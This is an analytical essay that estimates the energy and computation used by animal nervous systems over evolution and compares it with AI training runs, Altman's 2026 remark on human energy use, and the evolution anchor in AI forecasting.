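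At that rate, 1e21 worms use 1.6 TW, about 1.5% of the energy available to everything that doesn't photosynthesise, so food supply doesn't rule out Cotra's number. This power use is about three times the 0.5 TW for nematodes in the table of animal groups, because Bar-On and colleagues' estimate of 0.02 billion tons of carbon in nematodes is only enough for about 3e20 worms of this size.

Over 600 million years, 1e21 nematodes would have used 3e28 J, including about 1.2e27 J in their nervous systems. If the middle estimate is right, the nervous systems of all animals used roughly eight times as much as those of the nematodes. Nematodes are by far the most numerous animals, but they are not the main users of energy.

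The same numbers can be used to check Cotra's figure of 1e4 FLOP/s per worm. If 4% of a worm's energy goes to its neurons, they run on 6.4e-11 watts and get about 1.6e14 FLOP per joule. This is only three times the human brain's rate, even though Cotra estimated the worm's computation from its synapses without considering energy. The agreement is partly luck, given how uncertain both rates are, but it does show that Cotra's figure doesn't require impossibly efficient neurons.

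### Which inputs matter most

| Input | Method | Range | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per neuron | Neuron count | 2e-13 to 2.3e-10 W | 3 |
| Neurons alive today | Neuron count | 1e23 to 1e25 | 2 |
| Animals' metabolic power today | Share of metabolism | 5 to 50 TW | 1 |
| Nervous system's share | Share of metabolism | 1 to 10% | 1 |
| Past average compared with today | Both | 0.3 to 1 | 0.5 |
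| Time since the first neurons | Both | 540 to 800 million years | 0.2 |

The estimate based on metabolism is more reliable because the food supply limits it. Overestimating animals' metabolism by a factor of a hundred would imply that they eat many times more food than exists, whereas a neuron count could be wrong by that much without anyone noticing. Measuring the energy per neuron in more small animals could greatly narrow its range, since much of that range comes from applying a figure for mammals to creatures that couldn't survive at that rate. The range is still much narrower than Shulman and Bostrom's range for FLOP per neuron.

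Training Grok 4 took about 1.1e15 J. The middle estimate for all nervous systems, 1e28 J, is about nine trillion times as much, with a range from about 300 billion to 90 trillion times. AI companies leave experiments and failed models out of these training figures, but even if those used a thousand times as much energy as the final run, nervous systems would still have used about nine billion times as much as the whole project.

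## Whether evolution is the counterpart of pretraining

Nervous systems have used about 1e28 J and Grok 4's training about 1.1e15 J, but comparing them only makes sense if both processes did the same sort of job. The first and usually largest stage of a training run is pretraining, in which a model starts with random parameters and learns to predict large amounts of data, much of it text. People get the equivalent abilities partly by inheriting them and partly by learning after birth. The more they inherit, the stronger the case for counting evolution's energy on the human side. If they learn nearly everything, the human side includes only the energy in the food they eat while growing up.

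### Altman's remark

Altman brought evolution into the public argument on 20 February 2026, in an interview with The Indian Express in New Delhi, on the sidelines of the India AI Impact Summit. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (2026), the interviewer had mentioned claims that one ChatGPT query uses as much energy as charging a smartphone several times. Antena 3's *Declaraţia ciudată a lui Sam Altman care ne arată cum gândesc miliardarii* reports that Altman instead called it unfair to compare training a model with a human answering a single question.

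"It also takes a lot of energy to train a human," Altman said. He counted 20 years of life and all the food a person eats in that time, and added the evolution of "the hundred billion people that have ever lived", who learned to avoid predators and to do science. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage*, he considers it fair to compare the energy a trained model uses to answer a question with the energy a human uses to do the same. He thought AI had "probably" caught up on that measure.

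Altman mentioned evolution to make the point that humans need training too. The comparison he recommended leaves out training for both humans and AI, so it doesn't count the energy evolution used.

Many of the replies objected to comparing people with machines at all. Sridhar Vembu, chief scientist of the software company Zoho, wrote that he didn't want to see technology equated with human beings. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman: Know What Else Used a Lot of Energy?* quotes people on social media who called the remark "dystopian", and criticises the lack of regulation requiring data centres to disclose how much energy they use. Futurism argued, in Antena 3's summary, that what it takes to raise people at least sustains civilisation, while the benefits of AI are still doubtful.

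In an essay for The Atlantic, republished by Ubiratã Online, Matteo Wong also thinks the comparison is wrong in principle. He adds that a brain uses less energy than an AI model to answer a simple question, and that people worry about AI's electricity use mainly because of climate change, which human evolution didn't cause.

The first of these can be checked against a figure Altman gave in June 2025, 0.34 watt-hours for the average ChatGPT query (quoted in Willison 2025). That is about 1,200 joules, or what a 20-watt brain uses in a minute. (It is also about 2% of a smartphone charge, if the battery holds 15 watt-hours.) Answering a question in five seconds takes only 100 joules of brain energy, so Wong is right about simple questions. But a person who spends an hour writing a report uses 72,000 joules in the brain and 350,000 in the whole body, 60 to 300 times as much as the average query.

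But a query that produces a whole report probably uses much more energy than the average query, and Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that Altman's figure is older than GPT-5 and its successors. Hard thinking also barely changes the brain's power use, so a person needs almost no extra energy to answer a question. Altman could be right about long tasks, but one average figure from 2025 isn't enough evidence.

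His "hundred billion people" also mixes biological inheritance with cultural inheritance. Most of those people were born after the modern brain had evolved, and their main contribution was knowledge, such as how to farm and write. Johar, in *The Future of Being Human, Quietly Being Defined?*, interprets the remark as a claim about the knowledge, tools and institutions that people inherit from earlier generations. A model can get much of that knowledge from text, but it can't get the brain's layout, which biological evolution produced, that way.

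### What a newborn starts with

The argument for counting evolution is that it did most of the training, and childhood is a short final stage. On this view, a trained model corresponds to an adult, since both can already do useful work, but no stage of human life corresponds to an untrained model, which produces only gibberish. A newborn's brain already has connected, specialised regions, and drives such as hunger that determine what the baby will find rewarding. You would have to go back to roughly the first neurons to find an ancestor with a nervous system as unformed as an untrained model.

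The clearest evidence that brains have built-in abilities comes from animals that have had no chance to learn. A foal can stand within an hour or two of birth. A newly hatched sea turtle heads for the water without a parent to follow, and a spider that grows up alone can still spin a web. Human babies are much more helpless, so it is harder to tell what they start with. Cotra suggests they may have some grasp of faces, the structure of language, the edges of objects and simple physics.

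Better evidence for humans comes from comparing species with the same upbringing. A kitten that grows up alongside a baby hears the same conversations but never learns to talk. In the twentieth century, psychologists raised a few chimpanzees in human homes, and the chimpanzees didn't learn to talk either. Chimpanzees have poor control over their voices, but even the ones that learned signs didn't get much beyond short strings of them. The child, the kitten and the chimpanzee had similar data to learn from, so the large difference in their language ability must come mostly from what they inherited.

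People also seem to need much less data than models do. OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Cotra calculates that reading this much at human speed would take about 100 lifetimes, counting a lifetime as 32 years of reading day and night. AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, needed about 10,000 lifetimes of experience, and OpenAI's system for the game Dota 2 needed about 200. These figures are from 2020 or earlier, and newer language models train on far more text. People may need less data because evolution has already done the rest of the learning.

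Another possible explanation is that evolution gave us a better way to learn. A child might need fewer examples because the brain gets more out of each one, even if it starts with hardly any knowledge of the world. The evidence from kittens and chimpanzees fits both explanations. In AI, inherited knowledge corresponds to knowledge a model gets from pretraining, whereas an inherited way of learning corresponds to the code developers write before pretraining starts.

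### The genome as code

Steven Byrnes, in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, argues for the second correspondence. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work.) He starts from the fact that both evolution and AI training have two levels. An outer process, natural selection or the training procedure, repeatedly modifies an inner one, the brain or the model. This makes it tempting to match the outer processes with each other, but Byrnes prefers to match them as follows, using a program that learns to play Pac-Man:

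| Human intelligence | Artificial intelligence |
|---|---|
| Genome | The code for training and running the program |
| Learning within a lifetime | Training the program |
| How an adult thinks and acts | The trained program |

Evolution has no row in this table because the engineers who wrote the code have taken its place.

Byrnes argues that people will go on writing learning algorithms themselves. Automated search works best when an algorithm takes so little computation to run that the search can test it millions of times, and when it is too complicated for a person to design. A program that recognises trucks in photographs meets both conditions, because it can process thousands of images a second and nobody could write down everything that makes a truck look like a truck. Testing a learning algorithm, however, can keep a supercomputer busy for weeks, and the principles behind it are fairly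 simple. Byrnes also cites the history of engineering, in which the Wright brothers borrowed ideas from soaring birds rather than breeding thousands of random aircraft and keeping the ones that flew furthest.

If Byrnes is right, AI training should be compared with one brain during the years it spends learning. Cotra takes this to be about a billion seconds, or 32 years, which at 1e15 FLOP/s comes to 1e24 FLOP. GPT-4's training took about 20 times as much computation, and Grok 4's about 500 times. Grok 4's training also used about 55,000 times as much energy as the brain uses in those years. Humans are therefore far more efficient learners than AI models if evolution is left out, but far less efficient if it is included.

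However, language models can learn some things without any change to their parameters. A model shown a few examples of an unfamiliar task can often continue the pattern. The method it uses came from pretraining rather than from an engineer, much as the brain's ability to learn came from natural selection. Byrnes acknowledges that GPT-3 is a learning algorithm in this sense, but doubts that this type of learning is enough for AGI. He expects AGI to keep updating what it knows while it works, as people do, and compares a mind that couldn't do this to an amnesiac.

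This suggests that pretraining partly corresponds to both processes, because it supplies facts about the world, which people mostly learn during their lives, and some ability to learn, which people inherit. Wong notes that about a week before the essay, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, had compared training to both evolution and everyday learning. Amodei also considers language models blank slates in ways that humans aren't, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*.

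Counting only one lifetime can also underestimate the energy a human ability requires. Raising one child reliably produces someone who can talk and recognise a dog, but very rarely a world champion at Go. If ten thousand children have to study the game seriously for one to become champion, the energy needed to produce a human champion includes all ten thousand childhoods. Training a Go program produces a champion much more reliably. This is a reason to count more than one brain when a model's ability is rare among humans, but the extra brains belong to people alive now rather than their ancestors. Even ten thousand people eating until they are 20 use only 6e14 J, about half as much as Grok 4's training.

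### What fits into 750 megabytes

A compromise is to accept that evolution contributed a lot, but to measure its contribution by how much information parents pass on. The human genome has about three billion letters. Each letter is one of four chemicals, so it takes two bits to store, and the whole genome takes about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes.

The genome is too small to describe an adult brain in detail. Even if all of it were used to describe the brain's 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, it would have less than a ten-thousandth of a bit for each. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, over 400 times as much as the genome. The genome can therefore hold rules for growing a brain and some built-in behaviour, but it can't hold nearly as much knowledge as a language model gets from pretraining.

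This is good evidence that evolution did something different from pretraining, and it supports Byrnes's comparison with code. But it doesn't show that evolution's contribution was small. Mice and humans have genomes of essentially the same length, so a genome's length is a poor guide to the kind of brain it produces.

The amount of information is also a poor guide to how much work it took to find. A six-digit lock code contains about 20 bits. If the lock opens only when the whole code is right, with no other feedback, finding the code can take a million tries. If each dial clicks at the right digit, it takes at most 60. The code is the same length in both cases, but finding it can take over ten thousand times as much work when the feedback is poor.

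Natural selection gives sparse feedback, so it is more like the lock without clicks. If you divide the 1e28 J that nervous systems have used by the 6e9 bits of the human genome, you get 1.7e18 J per bit, which is enough for about 1,500 training runs the size of Grok 4's. The same energy also produced the genomes of every other animal, and much of the human genome has nothing to do with the brain, so this figure shouldn't be taken as the energy needed to produce one bit. But it does show that you can't infer much about the energy used from the size of the result.

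Cotra's genome anchor is a serious attempt to get from the size of the genome to an amount of computation. It supposes that a very capable model would need about as many parameters as the genome has bytes, 7.5e8, while running at 1e16 FLOP/s. Each example in its training would last between one and 32 years of simulated experience, because evolution had to wait about that long to find out whether a set of genes had worked. With a typical length of five years and one example per parameter, the training would take:

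7.5e8 examples × 1.6e8 seconds × 1e16 FLOP/s ≈ 1e33 FLOP

This is a hundred million times less than her estimate of 1e41 FLOP for evolution. It is lower because it assumes that a training procedure needs only about one example per parameter, and natural selection certainly needed more.

Cotra doubts that developers could design such a model. It would do over ten million FLOP per parameter every second, while ordinary neural networks do 1 to 100 each time they run. To build it, researchers would have to work out how the genome's short instructions produce a brain, or invent something just as compact.

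She also applies the idea to mice. A model a tenth the size of a mouse's brain, running at 1e11 FLOP/s, might be able to learn new video games as well as a person. If training it took one hour-long example per byte of the mouse genome, the training would use only 2.7e23 FLOP and cost about $2.25 million at 2020 prices. Many companies could have afforded that, but by 2020 researchers had tried and failed to make models that could learn complex games within minutes. Cotra regards their failure as substantial evidence against the genome anchor. Models have become much more capable since then, but GPT-4's training used about 80 times as much computation as the mouse estimate, and Grok 4's used nearly 2,000 times as much.

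### Text written by evolved people

Another objection to counting evolution's energy is that language models depend on evolution too, since humans design them and wrote the text they learn from. If evolution's energy counts toward a person's total, it should count toward a model's too. Critics on social media made a similar argument in response to Altman's remark, saying he would have to add the energy of everyone whose writing ChatGPT learned from.

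Suppose evolution used E joules, training a model takes T and feeding a person for 20 years takes L. If we count evolution's energy on both sides, the totals are E + T for the model and E + L for the person. The difference is T − L, which is about 1.1e15 J for Grok 4 however large E is. The ratio is almost exactly 1, because E is so much larger than T and L. With E at 1e28 J, the model's total is higher by about one part in nine trillion. Even if training had taken a thousand times as much energy, the totals would agree to within one part in a billion, so the ratio is almost the same for an efficient model and a wasteful one.

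You could count only the energy people used to write the model's training text. GPT-3's 300 billion tokens are roughly 225 billion words. At one word per second, which Cotra considers a good typing speed, one person would take about 7,000 years to type them without a break. At 97 watts, the typist would use 2e13 J, about 2% of the energy used to train Grok 4. But the writers also had to think, and before that grow up and learn to write. If you include their childhoods, it is hard to justify leaving out their ancestors, and including those brings the total back to 1e28 J.

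One reply is that a person inherits much more from evolution than a model does, because a child gets the brain's design directly and a model gets only what people wrote down. Some models learn without even human examples. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned Go entirely by playing against itself. People still designed AlphaZero, but they also design kettles, and nobody counts the energy spent on the engineer's evolution as part of a kettle's energy use. If we counted it, the total for every human-designed product would be about 1e28 J.

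This reply shows that the model depends less on evolution in some respects. But it counts the energy used to design the brain while leaving out the energy used to design the model, on the grounds that people designed it.

A better reply is to compare how efficiently evolution and AI research each search for a good design, which depends on what each process started with and how much energy it then used. Evolution started with animals that had a few neurons, while AI research started with human researchers, an enormous amount of text and a working example of intelligence to study. On this view, evolution's energy helped produce AI research's starting point, so it isn't part of the energy AI research used. It counts only on the human side, and the symmetry objection therefore fails.

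However, the reply also means that if AI research reached a capable design with far less energy than evolution, its starting point may explain much of the difference. The comparison therefore can't show that gradient descent, the method that adjusts a model's parameters, would have beaten natural selection if both had started from nothing.

### One more or the first one

People who argue about AI's energy use often have different questions in mind, and evolution matters for only some of them.

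| Question | Human side | AI side | Where evolution counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much energy does one more answer take? | 1,200 J of brain energy per minute of thought | About 1,200 J for an average query in 2025 | Neither side |
| How much does one more trained person or model take? | 6e10 J of food over 20 years | Almost nothing for a copy, 1.1e15 J for a new training run like Grok 4's | Neither side |
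| How much did the first one take? | About 1e28 J | The same 1e28 J, plus perhaps 1e18 J | Both sides |
| How efficient is the learning? | 1.3e10 J for one brain over 20 years | 1.1e15 J | Neither side |
| How efficient was the search for a design? | About 1e28 J | Perhaps 1e18 J, starting from human knowledge | Human side only |

(The figure of 1e18 J again allows a thousand times the final run's energy for experiments and failed models. The researchers' own food hardly matters. If 100,000 of them had worked for ten years each, they would have eaten about 3e15 J, or three times the energy of Grok 4's training.)

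Altman's 20 years of food belong in the second row, where the difference is that a developer can copy a trained model in minutes, while each new person has to grow up and learn to read from the beginning. If copies of Grok 4 did the work of more than 18,000 people, training it would have taken less energy than feeding those people until they were 20, though running the copies would take additional energy. But people don't raise children to get questions answered, and those 18,000 people would eat whether or not anyone trained a model. Futurism made a similar point in its reply to Altman.

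Spreading the energy used in training over later work is a reasonable compromise between the first two rows. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years works 80,000 hours. Dividing the food energy from their first 20 years over those hours adds about 210 watt-hours to the 97 their body uses in each hour of work. Counting childhood roughly triples the energy of an hour's work. If a model that took as much energy to train as Grok 4 answered a trillion queries, training would add 0.31 watt-hours to each, nearly doubling Altman's figure of 0.34. Both additions are large enough to matter, so Altman had a point about childhood.

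Doing the same with evolution doesn't give a useful answer. Dividing 1e28 J among the 117 billion people ever born gives each of them 8.5e16 J, nearly 80 times the energy of Grok 4's training. That share gets smaller with every birth, and if a trillion people eventually live, it will be about a ninth as large. The calculation also assigns all the energy to humans, although the same process produced every other animal. A person's share of evolution therefore depends on how long humanity lasts and which species you count, not on how efficiently that person thinks.

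For a decision about whether to build a data centre, only the energy that the decision could change is relevant. Nobody can now save any of the sunlight that fed our ancestors. Wong's point about the climate is strongest here. The carbon that ancient animals breathed out had mostly come from plants that had recently taken it from the air, so eating and breathing added little carbon to the atmosphere. A gas turbine at a data centre releases carbon that had been underground for millions of years. The energy in that gas also came from ancient sunlight, but people can still choose whether to burn the gas.

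## Whether evolution's cost shows what intelligence must cost

Forecasters instead use evolution's total to estimate the most computation that training a very capable AI should take. Ahuja and Schmidt call it a "soft upper bound." That much computation was enough for natural selection, so it should also be enough for AI developers whose methods are at least as efficient.

The evolution anchor, the figure of 1e41 FLOP for all animal nervous systems, can be treated as a best guess or as an upper bound. An upper bound can be correct but far too high to be a useful estimate. Some objections to the anchor are strong if it is a best guess and weak if it is a bound, while for others the reverse is true.

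### A bound and a best guess

Cotra uses the anchor in both roles. She wanted to know the smallest amount of computation that could train a transformative model with the methods of 2020, and divided her probability among six hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Median (FLOP) | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 1e28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 1e31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3e33 | 10% |
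| Neural network, medium horizon | 3e34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 1e38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 1e41 | 10% |
| More than any of these | | 10% |

(The neural-network hypotheses assume a model somewhat larger than the human brain, and extrapolate from existing models how much data it would need. The horizon is roughly how long the model has to act before anyone can tell how well it did. The medians are about half a minute, nine hours and a year.)

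The 10% for evolution is her probability that the true minimum is around 1e41 FLOP, so she doesn't think much of the anchor as a best guess. But the first six rows add up to 90%, her probability that evolution's amount of computation or less would be enough. She could see someone defending 75%, but not 50%.

Part of her confidence comes from the size of the number, which is almost twenty orders of magnitude more than anyone could reasonably have afforded in 2020. That much computation would allow a model hundreds of millions of times larger than the largest at the time, trained on far more data than the trends suggested it would need. No expert has experience with training at this scale, so she doubts that any could be confident it would fail. But the same lack of experience makes it hard to be confident of success, so this argument is better support for a probability well above zero than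 for 90%.

To turn FLOP into dates, she estimated how quickly computation would get cheaper, how much companies would spend on a training run and how quickly training methods would improve. Very capable AI becomes likely once companies can afford the required computation. Putting more weight on evolution therefore gives later dates, and for the last row of the table she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century.

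Sempere finds the bound more persuasive than the forecast as a whole. He accepts that rerunning evolution would probably produce something as intelligent as people, which doesn't depend on any particular view of neural networks. For someone who trusts the bound more than the forecast, it matters a lot whether 1e41 is the right number.

### Why evolution may have used too much

Natural selection favours intelligence only when it helps animals leave more descendants, and a better brain uses energy and takes longer to mature. Shulman and Bostrom point out that in a very dangerous environment an animal may die before its ability to learn pays off. Much of selection also acted on traits that have little to do with thinking, such as those involved in the contest between parasites and immune systems. The same lethal mutations recur over many generations, whereas a programmer running an artificial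 version of evolution could rule them out after the first few. A programmer could also set a series of gradually harder intelligence tests, so that the search was less likely to get stuck.

Cotra adds two more kinds of waste, population size and noise. The number of worms in a field depends on how much food there is, not on how many an efficient search would need. Reproductive success is also a noisy measure of how good a brain is, because the cleverest fish in a pond dies with the others when the pond dries up. If luck decides most outcomes, selection needs many animals to pick out a slightly better design. An AI developer could give every design the same test, with little noise, and repeat it as often as necessary.

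This waste is real, but nobody knows how to measure it. Shulman and Bostrom write that the savings "could be 5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude". Taking 25 orders off 1e41 FLOP would leave 1e16, which can't be enough to evolve a mind, since a human brain performs that many in ten seconds at 1e15 FLOP/s. Taking 25 orders off 3e51, the top of Shulman and Bostrom's own range, would leave 3e26, a little less than xAI used to train Grok 4. Because the savings are so uncertain, the total is almost useless as a best guess, although it could still be a good bound.

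According to Ahuja and Schmidt, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research thinks evolution is such an inefficient search that the anchor deserves 3% of the weight instead of 10%. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* also lists evolution's blindness among several reasons to expect that AI training could become much more efficient. It estimates that together these reasons could allow another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude of improvement, a range so wide that the estimate is very uncertain.

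By 2020 there was already some evidence that AI training could be more efficient than natural selection. AlphaStar's training took about 1e23 FLOP, which is less computation than one second of animal evolution by Cotra's figures. If AI training were only as efficient as natural selection, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the first animals with neurons, which were probably something like tiny jellyfish. Instead it could beat professional players at StarCraft II. The comparison is imperfect, because a jellyfish has to find food, avoid predators and reproduce, while AlphaStar can only play one game. But Cotra saw the same pattern in recognising objects and controlling movement, which natural selection has been improving in animals for a very long time.

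### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of AI for more than two decades, thinks forecasters should discard biological anchors. In Ahuja and Schmidt's summary, he argues that AI advances through new kinds of algorithm, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, so forecasters can't infer how much computation one method will need from how much another used. No amount of computation would have turned ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that mostly rephrased what the user typed, into GPT-3.

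This objection is convincing if the anchor is a best guess. You can't work out how much fuel a digger needs from how much food ants eat while moving the same pile of sand. The objection is much less convincing if the anchor is an upper bound, because a better method would only reduce the computation needed. Yudkowsky doesn't dispute that conclusion, since he expects new methods to bring very capable AI sooner than the anchors imply.

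Carl Shulman and another commenter replied that hardware drives most of the progress in algorithms. On their view, researchers find the best methods for a given amount of computation fairly soon after they can afford that much. If this is right, computation remains a reasonable guide to progress even though the methods keep changing.

The need for a new method could also delay transformative AI. Jennifer Lin, who reviewed Cotra's report, expects very capable AI to need something more efficient than current deep learning, and can imagine the breakthroughs taking much longer than 30 years. This threatens the 1e41 FLOP bound, because Cotra's 90% applies to the methods of 2020. If those methods can't produce a transformative model at any scale, 1e41 FLOP is enough only for someone who reruns evolution.

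### What evolution got free

Anyone who reran evolution would have to supply things that nature already provided. Lin lists three: a complex environment, simulated bodies that connect brains to it, and a range of possible brain designs as wide as the one evolution explored. If that range leaves out every design that works, more computation won't help. The range may also be the hardest of the three to supply. Connections in a real brain change throughout life and signals loop back through it in complicated ways, so researchers don't yet know how to write down all the options.

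Simulating the environment could take almost any amount of computation, since the earlier examples, from a single copy of Minecraft to an atom-by-atom simulation, differ by 32 orders of magnitude. Sempere quotes a scale from his colleague Misha Yagudin for judging how much this matters. If the environment adds 10% to the computation needed for the neurons, the difference is within the estimate's precision. If it needs ten times as much as the neurons, the estimate is a mistake, and if it needs ten billion times as much, the estimate is a disaster.

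A middle case is to use as much computation for the environment as for the neurons, which would only double the total. The neurons of Cotra's worms do 1e25 FLOP/s. The same amount spread over the Earth's surface of 5.1e14 square metres gives 2e12 FLOP/s to each square ten metres across, enough for four of the computers that Sempere thinks Minecraft requires. That seems like plenty to simulate a deer's surroundings, but it would also have to cover the surroundings of about 200 million worms in each square.

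Shulman and Bostrom would avoid much of this cost with a simpler environment that rewards reasoning. They add that testing a creature might take far fewer operations than simulating every neuron for its whole life. (Building real robots to avoid the cost of simulation would be worse, because they would have to evolve in real time, and that might take millions of years.)

Recent AI gives this view some support. AlphaZero needed only the rules of its games, and language models learn mainly from text, which takes hardly any computation to supply. But training a model on human writing isn't rerunning evolution. Models like these show that another route can take little computation, not that 1e41 FLOP would be enough to repeat evolution.

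### The power bill

Winfield made his estimate for the human line to show that evolving a human-level AI would take far too much energy. His formula for the energy cost of artificial evolution is:

E = g × p × e

Here g is the number of generations, p is the number of individuals in each, and e is the energy it takes to test one individual.

Some numbers from earlier sections show why the total would be so high. Suppose each test runs a brain-sized model through 20 simulated years. At 1e15 FLOP/s, a test takes 6e23 FLOP, which would use about 1.4e12 J in the data centre that trained Grok 4. Testing 10,000 individuals in each of 100,000 generations requires a billion tests and 1.4e21 J, about as much energy as all of humanity's technology uses in two and a half years.

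The full 1e41 FLOP would take about 2e29 J on the same hardware, or nearly 400 million years of humanity's energy use. That much energy is also about 20 times the middle estimate of what the animals' nervous systems used. Forethought estimates that chips could become about six orders of magnitude more energy-efficient if they approached the Landauer limit, which would reduce the total to nearly 400 years of humanity's energy use.

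Winfield is therefore right about a literal rerun of evolution for as far ahead as anyone can plan. Under the formula, developers could reduce the total by using small models, short tests and small populations, and they don't have to start with a whole brain. His argument doesn't apply to how developers train large models, because they use gradient descent, which doesn't test a billion separate individuals.

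### One success on one planet

The argument so far has assumed that producing human-level intelligence normally takes as much computation as evolution used, but we know only that this amount was enough on Earth.

Shulman and Bostrom compare the possibility that most planets with life eventually produce an intelligent species with the possibility that only one in 10^1000 does. Either way, everyone who wonders how hard it was for intelligence to evolve lives on a planet where it did. Because of this observation selection effect, we can't tell from our own existence which possibility is true.

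The bound depends on how often evolution produces intelligence, because a developer has no guarantee that a simulated Earth will produce it. If only one planet in a million succeeds, a simulation of one Earth will almost certainly run through 600 million years of evolution without producing intelligence. Simulating enough planets to expect one success would take a million times as much computation, or 1e47 FLOP.

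Philosophers disagree about how to reason in this situation. One rule, the self-indication assumption, is to favour hypotheses on which more observers like you exist. There would be vastly more of them if intelligence evolves easily, so the rule makes that possibility about 10^1000 times more likely than it would otherwise be. This would preserve the bound, but it would also outweigh almost any evidence biologists could discover, which many people find hard to accept.

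Under the main alternative, the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random pick from all observers of some kind. You then need evidence that the selection effect couldn't have produced, meaning things that evolved on Earth but didn't have to evolve for us to be here, such as echolocation in bats. Suppose echolocation evolves either on 1% of planets like ours or on all of them. Humans would exist without it, so finding it here multiplies the odds of the second option relative to the first by 100.

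### Octopuses and crows

Intelligent animals outside our own line provide similar evidence. The last ancestor we share with octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved large brains, good memories and the ability to use tools. Crows, whose ancestors separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools, and one called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Humans could have existed without any of these animals, so their intelligence suggests that getting from a simple nervous system to a clever animal probably doesn't take extraordinary luck.

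Shulman's slides list three explanations that fit these animals. First, human-level intelligence may also be fairly easy to reach. Second, the hard part may be getting from a crow or a chimpanzee to a human. Third, the worm-like ancestor may, by great luck, have had a nervous system that was unusually easy to build on, and passed that advantage on to all its descendants. Eyes show how the third could happen. Humans, flies and octopuses have very different eyes, but all use related light-sensitive proteins inherited from their common ancestor.

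The dispute over comb jellies is relevant here. If their neurons evolved separately from ours, as some biologists think, then neurons aren't very hard to evolve either, and the third explanation loses some of its appeal. (Shulman and Bostrom assume that nervous systems evolved only once.)

The absence of a second species with human-level intelligence is weaker evidence than it seems, because the first species to reach that level may usually prevent others from doing so. Humans have driven many species extinct, the other hominids are gone, and we now occupy the niche where a rival would have to develop.

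### What the timing adds

The dates of evolutionary events provide another clue. A step in evolution is hard if, on average, it would take longer than the whole period in which a planet can support life. Most planets never get through a few such steps, and observers evolve only on those that do. On those planets, every hard step must have happened unusually quickly, so a step that takes 20 billion years on average and one that takes 20 trillion will have taken about the same time.

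In the simplest model, the completion times are spread evenly over the habitable period, so the chance that all n steps finish within the first fraction x of that period is x^n. Earth can support life for roughly 5.5 billion years, about 1.1 billion of which remain, so x is 0.8. With seven hard steps, the chance of finishing this early is 0.8^7, or 21%, the figure Shulman and Bostrom quote from the economist Robin Hanson. With a hundred steps, it would be about 2 in 10 billion. Earth's history is therefore compatible with a handful of very unlikely steps but not with hundreds.

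In *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, Erdil uses this model to argue that the change from apes to humans happened too fast to be a hard step. With seven hard steps, the chance that any particular one took less than 10 million years is only about 1%. If most of what matters for general intelligence appeared during the change from apes to humans, the selection effect hardly affects the anchor.

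Shulman and Bostrom draw a weaker conclusion, that at most one hard step has occurred since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. The difference is about when the last step became possible. If only an ape could take it, it came quickly, and Erdil is right. If any reasonably clever animal could have taken it, it may have been possible for hundreds of millions of years, and it could have been extremely hard even though it finally happened in a short time.

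Erdil also estimated how large the correction could be if luck did play a part. He used a model of Hanson's in which a civilisation that expands through space arises on only about one planet in 1e20. The obvious correction would be to simulate 1e20 Earths, at 1e61 FLOP. But a single simulation that runs for longer is much more efficient. The chance of completing n hard steps in time t is proportional to t^n, as long as the chance is small, so running ten times longer makes success 10^n times more likely. To make up for odds of one in 1e20, the simulation has to run 10^(20/n) times longer:

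| Hard steps | Extra time and computation | Corrected anchor |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10^6.7 | 5e47 FLOP |
| 6 | 10^3.3 | 2e44 FLOP |
| 10 | 100 | 1e43 FLOP |

Ahuja and Schmidt report his conclusion as a correction of at most six orders of magnitude, which is close to the figure in the first row. Hanson gives a range of 3 to 12 steps, with about six as the typical value.

The one-in-1e20 estimate is the weakest input, because Hanson infers it partly from the absence of visible aliens. If intelligence is much rarer than that, the correction for luck has no clear upper limit. But the hardest steps may have been the origin of life or of complex cells, which AI developers don't have to repeat. The correction should cover only the steps after the first neurons, and those steps may not have required luck.

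### What has happened since 2020

Nobody has come close to using 1e41 FLOP, so the evolution anchor remains untested as a bound. It is easier to check as a best guess. Training Grok 4 took about 5e26 FLOP and training GPT-6 Astra took nearly 1e27, both about fourteen orders of magnitude below the anchor.

Models trained on roughly this scale already do a lot of expert work. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on Cotra's report, uses measurements by METR, an organisation that tests how long a task AI models can complete. When it was published, models could complete tasks that take a person hours, and almost those that take a full day. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models have now reached that limit.

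Cotra's figures assume the algorithms of 2020, so a fair test has to account for better methods since then. According to the retrospective, algorithmic progress has made each FLOP about three times as effective every year. Over six years, that is a factor of about 730, so Astra's training was equivalent to roughly 7e29 FLOP by 2020 standards. This is still eleven orders of magnitude less than 1e41.

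This is strong evidence that many kinds of expert work require far less computation than evolution used, at least for developers who can start from human text. It doesn't show how much computation the rest of human ability requires. The retrospective says that the 2050s now look too late for human-level AI, but also that nobody has built it yet. Cotra's forecast was for transformative AI, and today's models haven't changed the world that much.

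A version of this argument came up in the comments on Erdil's post, where one commenter called the evolution anchor "wildly improbable" because it failed to predict the success of deep learning. Erdil replied that an upper bound isn't supposed to predict that, and that the previous decade of progress wasn't strong evidence against a requirement of around 1e40 FLOP. His first point still holds, but the second is harder to defend now that models can do a day's skilled work. Someone who expects progress to stall before it reaches full human ability could still believe it.

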